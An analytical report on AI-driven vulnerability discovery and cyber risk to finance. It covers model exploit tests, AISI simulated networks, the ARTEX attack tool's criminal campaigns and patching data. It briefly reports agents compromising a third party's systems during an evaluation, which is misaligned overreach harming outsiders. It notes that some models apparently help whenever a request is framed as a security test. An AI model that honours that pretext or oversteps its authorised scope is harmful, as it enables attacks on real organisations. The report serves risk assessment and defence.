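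In June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, which also cut off American defenders. The ESRB's July report describes Glasswing as effectively halted and access as still revoked, but according to Kutler and Weldon, the restrictions had ended by then. The government let certain trusted partners regain access from 26 June and formally lifted the controls on 30 June, subject to negotiated conditions. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. On 9 July Bailey wrote that developers still reserved the most powerful versions of such models for trusted partners.

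The interruption was short, but if the head start lasts only four to eight months, even a few weeks are a substantial part of it. The interruption also supports the ESRB's worry that Europe's defences depend on decisions made in Washington.

### Why the danger might be overstated

The sceptics' best argument is that attackers can already break in without finding new flaws. They can buy stolen passwords, deceive employees, bribe insiders or use old, unpatched flaws, and all of these may cost less than developing a new exploit. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that cheaper bug finding does not translate directly into stronger attacks. They call frontier models' results technically impressive, but expect the main near-term effect to be a flood of reports, some useful and some worthless, that defenders have to deal with.

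This argument is more convincing for ordinary companies with weak defences than for well-defended targets. Buyers offer millions of dollars for a working iPhone exploit, which suggests that good ways into such targets are scarce. Payment and clearing systems, whose failure could be systemic, may well be defended more like an iPhone than like an ordinary company.

Another reply is that models can also help with the rest of an attack. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that running a full attack with Mythos would use about 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and cost $5,000–10,000. Several other frontier models would cost about a fifth as much, and the cheapest models as little as $50–100. But these estimates are for an attempt, which may well fail with a cheap model. Even Bailey accepts that success in simulations does not show that models can reliably attack well-defended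 targets, and that other evidence suggests the best models still struggle to operate reliably and covertly in more demanding conditions. He also wrote in July that organisations seemed to have used the models mainly for defence so far.

Other sceptics suspect the AI developers' motives. Ars Technica reported in April that people were debating whether Anthropic was hyping a fairly normal improvement. Readers of Schneier's blog circulated "The boy that cried Mythos", a critique by the security researcher Davi Ottenheimer. By one reader's summary, little remained of Anthropic's claims after setting aside two well-known exploits for already-patched flaws. Another reader, Clive Robinson, understood Ottenheimer to be warning that alarmed politicians would write overly broad laws that would benefit Anthropic. A third could find only three flaws credited to Claude in Firefox's release notes.

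Companies can profit from alarm about AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Anthropic sells access to Mythos, and during the same months it released Claude Security, a product that searches code for flaws. Kutler and Weldon mention that the security company Synack now offers a "Glasswing-Readiness Assessment".

But a warning can be true even if the company that gives it profits from it. Mozilla itself confirmed the flaws found in its software, and later classed 180 of the 271 as high severity, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Mozilla worked with Anthropic, so it is not fully independent, but the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos separately. Within weeks, an OpenAI model did slightly better than Mythos on the hardest tasks in those tests, which suggests that the abilities are real but also that Mythos was less exceptional than its announcement implied. As for politics, the first major government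 intervention after the alarm disabled two of Anthropic's own products. Thomas Vartanian, who directs a centre for financial technology and cybersecurity, told Kutler and Weldon that there is always hype when companies market new technology, but that Mythos seems to be "much more than a brilliant marketing strategy".

Sceptics can also point to a long record of predicted disasters that did not happen. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Concern in finance has grown much over the past decade. In a Bank of England survey from the first half of 2026, before the latest frontier models were announced, 82% of respondents put cyberattacks among the five biggest risks to the British financial system. Yet most incidents have stayed within one institution, and attackers used the Log4j flaw less than experts had predicted. A faulty update from the security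 company CrowdStrike in July 2024, rather than an attack, caused what the ESRB calls the largest operational incident in history. By some estimates, it cost the 500 largest US companies alone more than $5 billion.

This record should lower confidence in predictions of imminent catastrophe, but it cannot show that the risk is negligible. With a 5% chance of a systemic attack each year, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing none in twenty years. Some warnings may also have prevented the harm they predicted, as with Log4j, which defenders worked hard to contain.

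The ESRB replies that the record has been quiet because attacks seldom succeeded or overlapped, which AI may change. This makes past experience a weaker guide, but it is still useful because it also reflects what attackers want. A criminal gang, for example, usually needs its victims to remain able to pay, however cheap its exploits become.

### Those who leave the balance open

The Bank of England warns of the danger in its *Financial Stability Report* but does not predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It says the balance depends on how much further the models improve, how quickly malicious actors get access to them, and how quickly firms get faster at finding and fixing flaws. Because all three are very uncertain, the Bank considers three scenarios.

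In the best case, large firms, important suppliers and major open-source projects find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them on a large scale, and the backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable. Firms still have to divert money and staff to constant patching, and come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their defence.

The intermediate scenario is less favourable, even though the largest firms defend themselves well. Smaller shared suppliers, common software components or a sector such as telecoms become the weak points, and problems there affect many institutions at once.

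In the worst case, attackers get better models quickly and firms adapt slowly. The backlog rises sharply, attackers exploit the same flaws at several firms at once, and suppliers cannot help all their customers in time. Disruption could then spread through payments, trading, clearing and settlement.

The Bank expects financial firms to patch much faster and more often in all three scenarios, so the accidental outages that Bailey warned of could occur even if Mozilla is right about the long run. Aldasoro and colleagues also treat the medium-term outcome as uncertain. They say it depends on who can use the best tools, who can pay for the computing power to run them, and what each side stands to gain.

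### The three disputed questions

Most of the disagreement between the authorities, the optimists and the sceptics comes down to three questions of fact:

1. Capability: can models find serious flaws in widely used software, turn them into working exploits and carry an attack through against a target that is actively defending itself? The authorities and the optimists largely agree that models can find the flaws. The sceptics doubt some of the claimed discoveries, and doubt even more that discoveries lead to successful attacks.
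2. Repair: do defenders remove flaws, and install the patches, before attackers can use them? Mozilla expects them to do so eventually, at least for software like its own. The ESRB expects attackers to stay ahead in the short to medium term.
3. Spread: when an attack or a hurried repair goes wrong, does the damage stay within one organisation, or does it reach many organisations through shared software, common suppliers and dependence on other sectors? The sceptics expect most failures to stay local, as they have in the past. The authorities fear that simultaneous attacks could overwhelm the arrangements that have so far contained them.

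## What AI models have found and broken into

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Outsiders could check little of this at first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) states that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and that publishing details of the others would be irresponsible. Since then, other companies and the British government have run their own tests, and criminals and spies have begun to use AI to attack real organisations.

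### The flaws Mythos found

Anthropic's researchers gave copies of Mythos a program's source code on an isolated machine and asked them to find a security flaw. Each copy studied a different file, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and either reported a flaw or concluded that there was none. Another copy filtered out reports of trivial problems. People almost never had to help after the first request.

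The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, the operating system Ozment had studied to see whether its flaws were running out. Its developers introduced the mistake in 1998, in code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived. An attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

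The second well-known discovery was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service relies on. A mistake from 2003 became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Fuzzing tools and human reviewers then missed it for 16 years, although FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs. Several hundred AI runs, costing roughly $10,000 in total, found other important flaws in the library.

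Neither of these flaws gives an attacker control of a machine. The first causes a crash, and Anthropic thought the second would be hard to exploit. A flaw in FreeBSD, a different operating system, was more dangerous. Without human help, Mythos wrote an exploit for it that gave anyone who could connect to a file server complete control of that server, even without a password.

Mythos also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers who share a computer isolated from each other, but it could not produce a working exploit. The program's developers had used a memory-safe language, but software that deals directly with hardware has to include some unsafe operations, and the flaw was in one of them. Rewriting old code in such languages therefore removes fewer flaws than advocates might hope, at least in this kind of software.

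Most of the flaws Anthropic described are memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. An automatic tool detects when a program accesses memory it should not, so mistaken reports are usually caught. All 112 reports of this kind that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sent to Mozilla were correct. Models may well raise more false alarms about other flaws, which have no such test. For example, if a banking website fails to check whether a customer may see a particular account, nothing crashes, and somebody has to work out what the programmers intended.

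### How much outsiders have confirmed

Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports before they went to maintainers. By April they had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched Mythos's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this held for the remaining reports, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

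That calculation probably overstates the model's performance. Anthropic sent the reports it considered most severe for review first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest, and the contractors checking Anthropic's claims were working for Anthropic. In April, most of the thousands were still what Pesoli and colleagues call candidate reports.

Anthropic offered one safeguard against exaggeration. It published digital fingerprints of some of its secret reports and exploits and promised to release the documents within 135 days of notifying the software's owner. Once a document is released, readers can check it against its fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic already had it in April, but not that the flaw is serious.

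Some confirmations came from people Anthropic did not pay to check its work. The OpenBSD flaw now has a patch, FFmpeg's maintainers fixed three flaws in their next version, and Mozilla confirmed 271 in Firefox. These hundreds of genuine flaws in heavily studied programs are enough to refute the suspicion that Anthropic had invented or greatly exaggerated the ability. In April, the total of several thousand was Anthropic's own estimate.

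### From flaws to working exploits

Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. It produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts from the flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages. Mythos did so 181 times in the same experiment. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos gained full control of ten fully patched programs and Opus 4.6 of none. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic's greatest concern was the model's ability to combine separate pieces into a complete attack.

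Soon after Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several zero-days. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker run commands on the server. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The company set 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared attack route. Astra solved 86 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

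Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions were not very good. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, though. One of Astra's successes, an exploit for a common browser, worked only because the testers had turned off the sandbox, which confines whatever a web page runs. An attacker would have needed a second exploit to get past the sandbox.

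OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports stronger results from the company's own experts. In it, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its safety rules for models that can attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

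Irregular nevertheless concluded that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and the experts who led OpenAI's assessment may have steered the model in useful directions. Either way, the best models can now exploit some carefully defended software, but nobody has shown that they can do so reliably.

### The institute's simulated company

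A working exploit is one step of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no product to sell, tries to measure the other steps as well. It began with narrow tasks that each test one skill. The tester plants a flaw in a small system, and the model has to find and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI has about 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require ten or more years of experience.

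No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises a later comparison in which Mythos scored 68.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, and the older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. Mythos and GPT-5.5 are too close to rank because AISI ran each task only about five times.

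AISI also compares models by how long the tasks they can do would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. The tasks had become too easy to measure further improvement.

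The more realistic test is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company with about 20 machines in four separate parts of its network. The model starts with access to the network, and along the way it has to steal passwords saved in a browser, exploit a web application and set up a way to get back in later. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. The first version of Mythos that AISI tested took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

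AISI later received a newer version of Mythos, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the AISI report. With so few attempts, luck could easily account for that difference. But the newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks the two versions explain some of the argument about whether Mythos was overhyped. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and some people who saw little difference between the models were using that version in their comparison. The members of Project Glasswing received the newer, stronger version.

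The Last Ones is an easy target in several respects. It contains vulnerabilities that AISI put there, and it has no defensive software and nobody watching for intruders. A model is not penalised for setting off alarms. A real attacker would also have to get into the network first. AISI therefore concluded from the April results only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access.

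### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It represents a company that does sensitive research and has separate office, management and research networks. Administrators use a dedicated machine, and software on the computers looks for signs of attack. Most importantly, AISI did not deliberately include a route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had reached the research network's central administrator account without human help.

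| Model | Simulation | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the run counts for the two Astra models and adds that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Luck is not a plausible explanation this time, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, and a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of doing that.

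The models also formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

The test was still easier than a real attack, and in one respect easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no passwords. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, used no cloud services and had no employees. No human or AI security team responded to the intrusion, so the test did not show whether a model could stay hidden from one.

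Other features of the test held the models back. They worked without a human expert who might have steered them past difficulties, and AISI thinks larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' technical skill, but it is less convincing as a description of what attackers could achieve against a company with a good security team, since the models did not have to avoid detection in the test and may do much worse when they must.

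Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, made a similar distinction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but noted that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real companies. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

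### What cheaper and open models can do

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, with older closed models. The better open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026 and matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

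AISI did not ask the open models to look for the flaws that Mythos had found in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, so it is unknown whether they could find them. Opus 4.6 found many real flaws in Firefox but almost never managed to exploit them. If GLM-5.2 has a similar mix of abilities, it would already be useful for finding flaws, but a human or a stronger model would have to write most of the exploits.

The open models might not keep catching up at the same speed. Their makers narrowed the gap to models from before April 2026, but AISI warns that this does not predict whether they will match the larger jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. Assuming a lag of 4 to 6 months, Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's during 2027.

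Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back in the meantime. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack with Mythos would cost $5,000–10,000 at current cloud prices, depending on the mix of tokens, because those a model writes cost more than those it reads. Their estimate is based on 100 million tokens, which is also AISI's limit for each attempt at The Last Ones. At the first Mythos version's success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker would spend about $17,000–33,000 for each success, and at 6 in 10 about $8,000–17,000.

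Aldasoro and colleagues' estimates for other models look high. They imply that an attack with Claude Opus 4.8 costs $1,000–2,000, but AISI calculated that 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the second open model. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens and cost $168. Discounts for text that a model rereads, which makes up much of a long run, may explain part of the discrepancy.

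These figures exclude the cost of getting into the network, renting computers to attack from, and starting again after a security team notices. For a well-organised group, these costs are likely to matter more than the price of tokens. A cheap model may also waste money if it never finishes the attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost almost nothing to run on The Last Ones, but it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models even when it was new.

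### What attackers have done with AI

In Verizon's figures from 2025, intruders got in through stolen logins slightly more often than through software flaws. Reported breaches rose sharply that year, but Aldasoro and colleagues caution that such data describe the type of incident better than the tools behind it, because attackers do not report what they used. The figures also predate Mythos, so they are mainly useful as a baseline.

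The best-documented AI campaigns since then involve ARTEX, a program that its developer published in the summer of 2026 for people to test the security of their own systems. Shivam describes how it works in *ARTEX explained*. An operator names a target and a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX divides the goal into smaller tasks and gives them to several AI agents, which use existing security tools to look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others.

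On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks. The FBI found that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with little technical skill could use the tool to attack many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The developer, who denied responsibility for the crimes, had withdrawn ARTEX in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November the security company Check Point had found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel.

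iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the main cases:

- A group that Microsoft links to China attacked ConnectWise, a supplier of IT software, and then used ARTEX to try to enter the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. The security company Huntress found at least 162 that the attackers had compromised.
- An attacker who combined ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code went after three large South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
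- South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records.
- A Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, used it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine.

If the reported figures are taken at face value, the attackers broke into about 7% of the ConnectWise customers they tried, and Vapor Panda broke into under 5% of its targets. Automation let them try so many targets that these low success rates still produced many victims. The count for Vapor Panda is disputed, however. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives about 140 breached targets in 11 days, and the two reports may be counting different things.

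Most of the attackers used models weaker than the best available. According to the FBI, the most popular choice was DeepSeek's Flash family, whose models are cheap, fairly capable and apparently help with anything the user describes as a security test. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding weaknesses in neglected systems, such as business partner portals, old services and links to outside suppliers. Amazon's security researchers found that some attackers also stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

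None of these accounts traces a break-in to a zero-day discovered by an AI model. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not explain AI's role. During 2026, models also entered real organisations' systems while being tested. In one case, OpenAI acknowledges, agents compromised a third party's systems during a cyber evaluation.

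The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that there have been none. Investigators who find an unfamiliar exploit may learn which flaw it uses, but the exploit may not show whether a person or a model found that flaw. An intelligence service with a valuable zero-day would also use it sparingly and try not to leave evidence.

### Why the tests are ahead of the attacks

In tests, the best models discover new flaws, write exploits for them and take over a fairly well-protected network, but in the known attacks, weaker models help people break into neglected systems in familiar ways. One possible reason is that developers restrict their strongest models and monitor how customers use them, so attackers use what they can download or buy cheaply. Attackers may also have little need for anything better. The Flash models they favour are cheap relatives of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came nowhere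 near finishing The Last Ones, yet the attackers' intrusions succeed. So either many real organisations are easier to enter than AISI's weakly defended company, or human operators and ARTEX's ready-made tools make up for what the models lack.

Both explanations are probably true, for different targets. The sceptics are right that ordinary break-ins do not depend on zero-days, and the ARTEX cases support this. But those cases contradict the idea that AI changes little until it can get past a good security team. One supplier's customers faced more than 2,000 attempts in a single campaign, and an attacker of modest skill can now work at that scale. This supports the IMF staff's argument that the danger comes more from the number of attacks than from their novelty.

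There is much less evidence about the systems whose failure would be most serious. A large payment or clearing system probably has a security team watching it day and night, and no public test has yet measured a frontier model against such a team. AISI has said it will add active defenders to its simulations. Open models with Astra's abilities, if they arrive in 2027 as Haigh expects, would be a harsher test. Attacks on well-defended organisations should then become more common if lack of access to such models has been the main obstacle. If attackers simply prefer easy targets, there will be more intrusions like those with ARTEX, and attacks on the best-defended systems will increase less.

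## Whether flaws are repaired before they are exploited

In 2026, AI helped the largest software makers find and fix flaws far faster than before. There is much less evidence that the owners of the affected machines install patches faster.

### The surge in patches

Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday each month. In the first half of 2026 it fixed about 40% more flaws this way than a year earlier, and from July to November about eight times as many. IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), a Chinese report on counts by the news site BleepingComputer, gives these figures:

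| Period | Flaws fixed in 2025 | Flaws fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January–June | 549 | 762 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a slightly lower count for November, 1,093, and the difference matches the 142 flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser that BleepingComputer included. Microsoft attributes much of the increase to AI. In July it had warned customers to expect a sharp rise, partly because it was using an AI system to scan its own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026).

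Firefox's surge in fixes came earlier. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the number of security bugs Mozilla fixed each month rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Pesoli and colleagues put the April total at 423, including the 271 that Mythos helped to find. A Firefox release in November fixed almost 100 CVEs (catalogued flaws). This might be an early sign that the browser is running out of flaws, as Mozilla hopes, but the figure isn't directly comparable with April's, which counts bugs fixed over a whole month, because one CVE can cover several bugs. A November release of Google's Chrome, another heavily studied browser, still had 213 fixes.

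The public catalogue of vulnerabilities has grown too. The near-doubling of critical CVEs after 1 April 2026 is based on only seven weeks of data, because Aldasoro and colleagues stopped counting on 18 May. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 57,883 new entries of all severities in the first eight months of 2026. That is about 80% more per month than in 2025, when the catalogue gained 48,244 according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Part of the growth is unrelated to AI, because more organisations can now issue CVEs.

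### How quickly attackers follow

Security companies' estimates of the time to exploit range from three days to almost three months, mainly because the companies measure different things. In the table below, Flashpoint's figures come from TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* (2026). VulnCheck's come from two Infosecurity Magazine articles, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) and *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Rapid7's come from Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

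| Company | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | Average time to exploit | 745 days, several years earlier | 44 days in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Median time to exploit | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication | 29% in 2025 | 23% in the first half of 2026 |
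| Rapid7 | Average time to exploit, serious flaws only | None given | 3 days in the third quarter of 2026 |

The sources count different flaws, so the figures do not show a fall from 745 days to three. Rapid7 followed 43 serious flaws that attackers had just begun to exploit. VulnCheck also includes old flaws that attackers first exploited years after publication, which makes its median longer. All the figures exclude the great majority of flaws, which are not known to have been exploited.

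Attackers seem to be getting faster, but most of the decline in Flashpoint's average came before Mythos. The share of flaws that attackers used by the day of publication was 24% in 2024, so it rose and then fell back. These numbers are better evidence of a long trend than of a sudden effect of frontier models.

For defenders, the fastest attacks matter more than the average one. An organisation that patches within 30 days is safe from an attacker who needs 80 days to exploit a flaw, but not from one who needs three. No patching schedule helps against attacks that come before a patch is released.

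Experiments show how much AI could speed up exploitation. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* describes one from May, in which researchers used Claude Code to study a patch for Drupal, a program for running websites. They started as soon as the patch came out and had a working exploit 51 minutes later, though Claude got stuck once and needed human help. The column estimates that an expert without AI would have taken at least a couple of days. The head of Miggo Security described a similar case to SC Media, in which a researcher took an hour and spent $10 on tokens, without using a frontier model.

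*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack campaign against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop and test exploits for recently published flaws rather than zero-days, broke into the first system in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

A patch can draw attention to a flaw even if the software's maker thinks an attack is unlikely. In June, Microsoft rated exploitation of a serious Windows flaw as "less likely". Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, disagreed. He told customers to patch quickly because researchers everywhere would be working backwards from the patch to an exploit, according to Help Net Security's *Record Microsoft Patch Tuesday, fresh zero-day* (2026).

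### How long installation takes

The credit rating agency Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for other flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, the data date from February 2026, so patching may have become faster since then.

Repair time depends heavily on the type of machine. According to Microsoft figures reported in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, the median is about two weeks for Windows workstations and over a month for Windows servers. Linux servers can take more than ten weeks, and network appliances, such as the firewalls between an organisation and the internet, can take more than a year.

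Organisations say they are much faster. In a survey of 900 organisations by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 9% claimed to fix serious flaws within 24 hours and another 74% within a week. Miggo sponsored the survey, according to SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*. Respondents may have been thinking of the flaws they treat as emergencies, or may not know about the machines they have missed. Moody's figures are more convincing because they are based on data from a security ratings company, not on respondents' own estimates.

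The security company Detectify scanned the internet-facing systems of 1,293 customers and found that between 86% and 97% of their open serious flaws, depending on the region, were over 90 days old. This doesn't necessarily mean that most flaws are repaired slowly, because the count leaves out flaws that have already been fixed. A team that learns of 100 flaws a month, fixes 95 within a week and never fixes the other five would have 120 open flaws after two years, and 105 of them, or 88%, would be over three months old. Detectify's repair rates are more direct evidence of slow repair. Financial firms fixed only 31% of serious flaws within 90 days of detection, and public bodies 8% (Help Net Security, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, 2026).

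There is some evidence that repairs are getting faster. Among customers of the security testing company Synack, the average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. But organisations that pay for regular testing probably patch faster than most, and 38 days is still far too slow to stop an attacker who can use a patch to develop an exploit within hours.

### The risks of hurrying

A bank could not safely install a patch within 51 minutes of its release, because it has to test the patch first. The ESRB adds that banks normally assess the risk of each vulnerability separately, which becomes a bottleneck when hundreds of serious ones arrive at once.

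Microsoft combines many fixes into one update for each product, so customers do not have to install 1,400 separate patches. But security teams often have to test each update before installing it widely, and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports warnings that the volume of fixes is straining these teams. In one survey, a fifth of British security chiefs said they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Microsoft's monthly patch day.

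Patching faster can cause more outages, because updates are more frequent and may be tested less. The ESRB presents this as a likely danger, not a measured trend, and its main example is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Suppose each update to a bank's payment server has a 1% chance of causing an outage. With one update a month, the chance of at least one outage in a year is 11%. With one a week, it is 41%. If the bank halves its testing to keep up with weekly updates, and this doubles the chance of failure to 2% per update, the figure rises to 65%. Most of these outages would be short, but for a customer who cannot pay, an outage caused by a patch may be as bad as one caused by an attacker.

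Owners can also switch off the vulnerable function while they test the patch, but this helps little when the organisation needs that function all day, as with the part of a payment server that receives payments.

### When findings arrive faster than repairs

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats repair as a queue, like customers at a shop with too few cashiers. Let *U* be the number of hidden flaws in an organisation's software, and *B* its backlog of known but unrepaired ones. New code adds *η* flaws a month. The organisation used to find a share *λ* of the hidden flaws each month, and AI multiplies that share by *k*, so it now finds *kλU* flaws a month. It can repair *μ* a month. While there is a backlog to work on:

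- monthly change in *U* = *η* − *kλU*
- monthly change in *B* = *kλU* − *μ*

The backlog grows whenever *kλU* exceeds *μ*. Faghani's full version also accounts for findings that need no action and for flaws that disappear when an organisation retires or rewrites old software.

Imagine a company with 1,000 hidden flaws that finds 4% of them a month and can repair 50. It finds 40 in the first month and repairs them all. Any speed-up of more than 1.25 times would overload it at first. AI then triples discovery to 12% a month, so findings begin to arrive at a rate of 120 a month. If programmers add 30 new flaws a month and the company makes 50 repairs every month from the start, then after *t* months:

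- *U* = 250 + 750*e*^(−0.12*t*)
- *B* = 750(1 − *e*^(−0.12*t*)) − 20*t*

Findings fall to 50 a month after about 12.5 months as the hidden flaws run out, and the backlog peaks at about 333. The company clears the backlog after about 37 months.

| New flaws a month | Repairs a month | Peak backlog | Time until clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 333 | 37 months |
| 30 | 100 | 20 | 4 months |
| 60 | 50 | No peak | Never |

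Doubling repair capacity almost removes the problem, because the company can then repair most of the initial wave of flaws. If 60 new flaws appear each month and the company repairs only 50, the backlog reaches about 850 after three years and keeps growing by 10 a month.

That permanent backlog would have formed even if AI had not sped up discovery. Hidden flaws would have accumulated until, after about 17 months, the company was finding more than 50 a month. In the long run, a company has to repair flaws as fast as its programmers add them, however quickly it finds them. Faster discovery brings the overload forward and makes the first wave larger.

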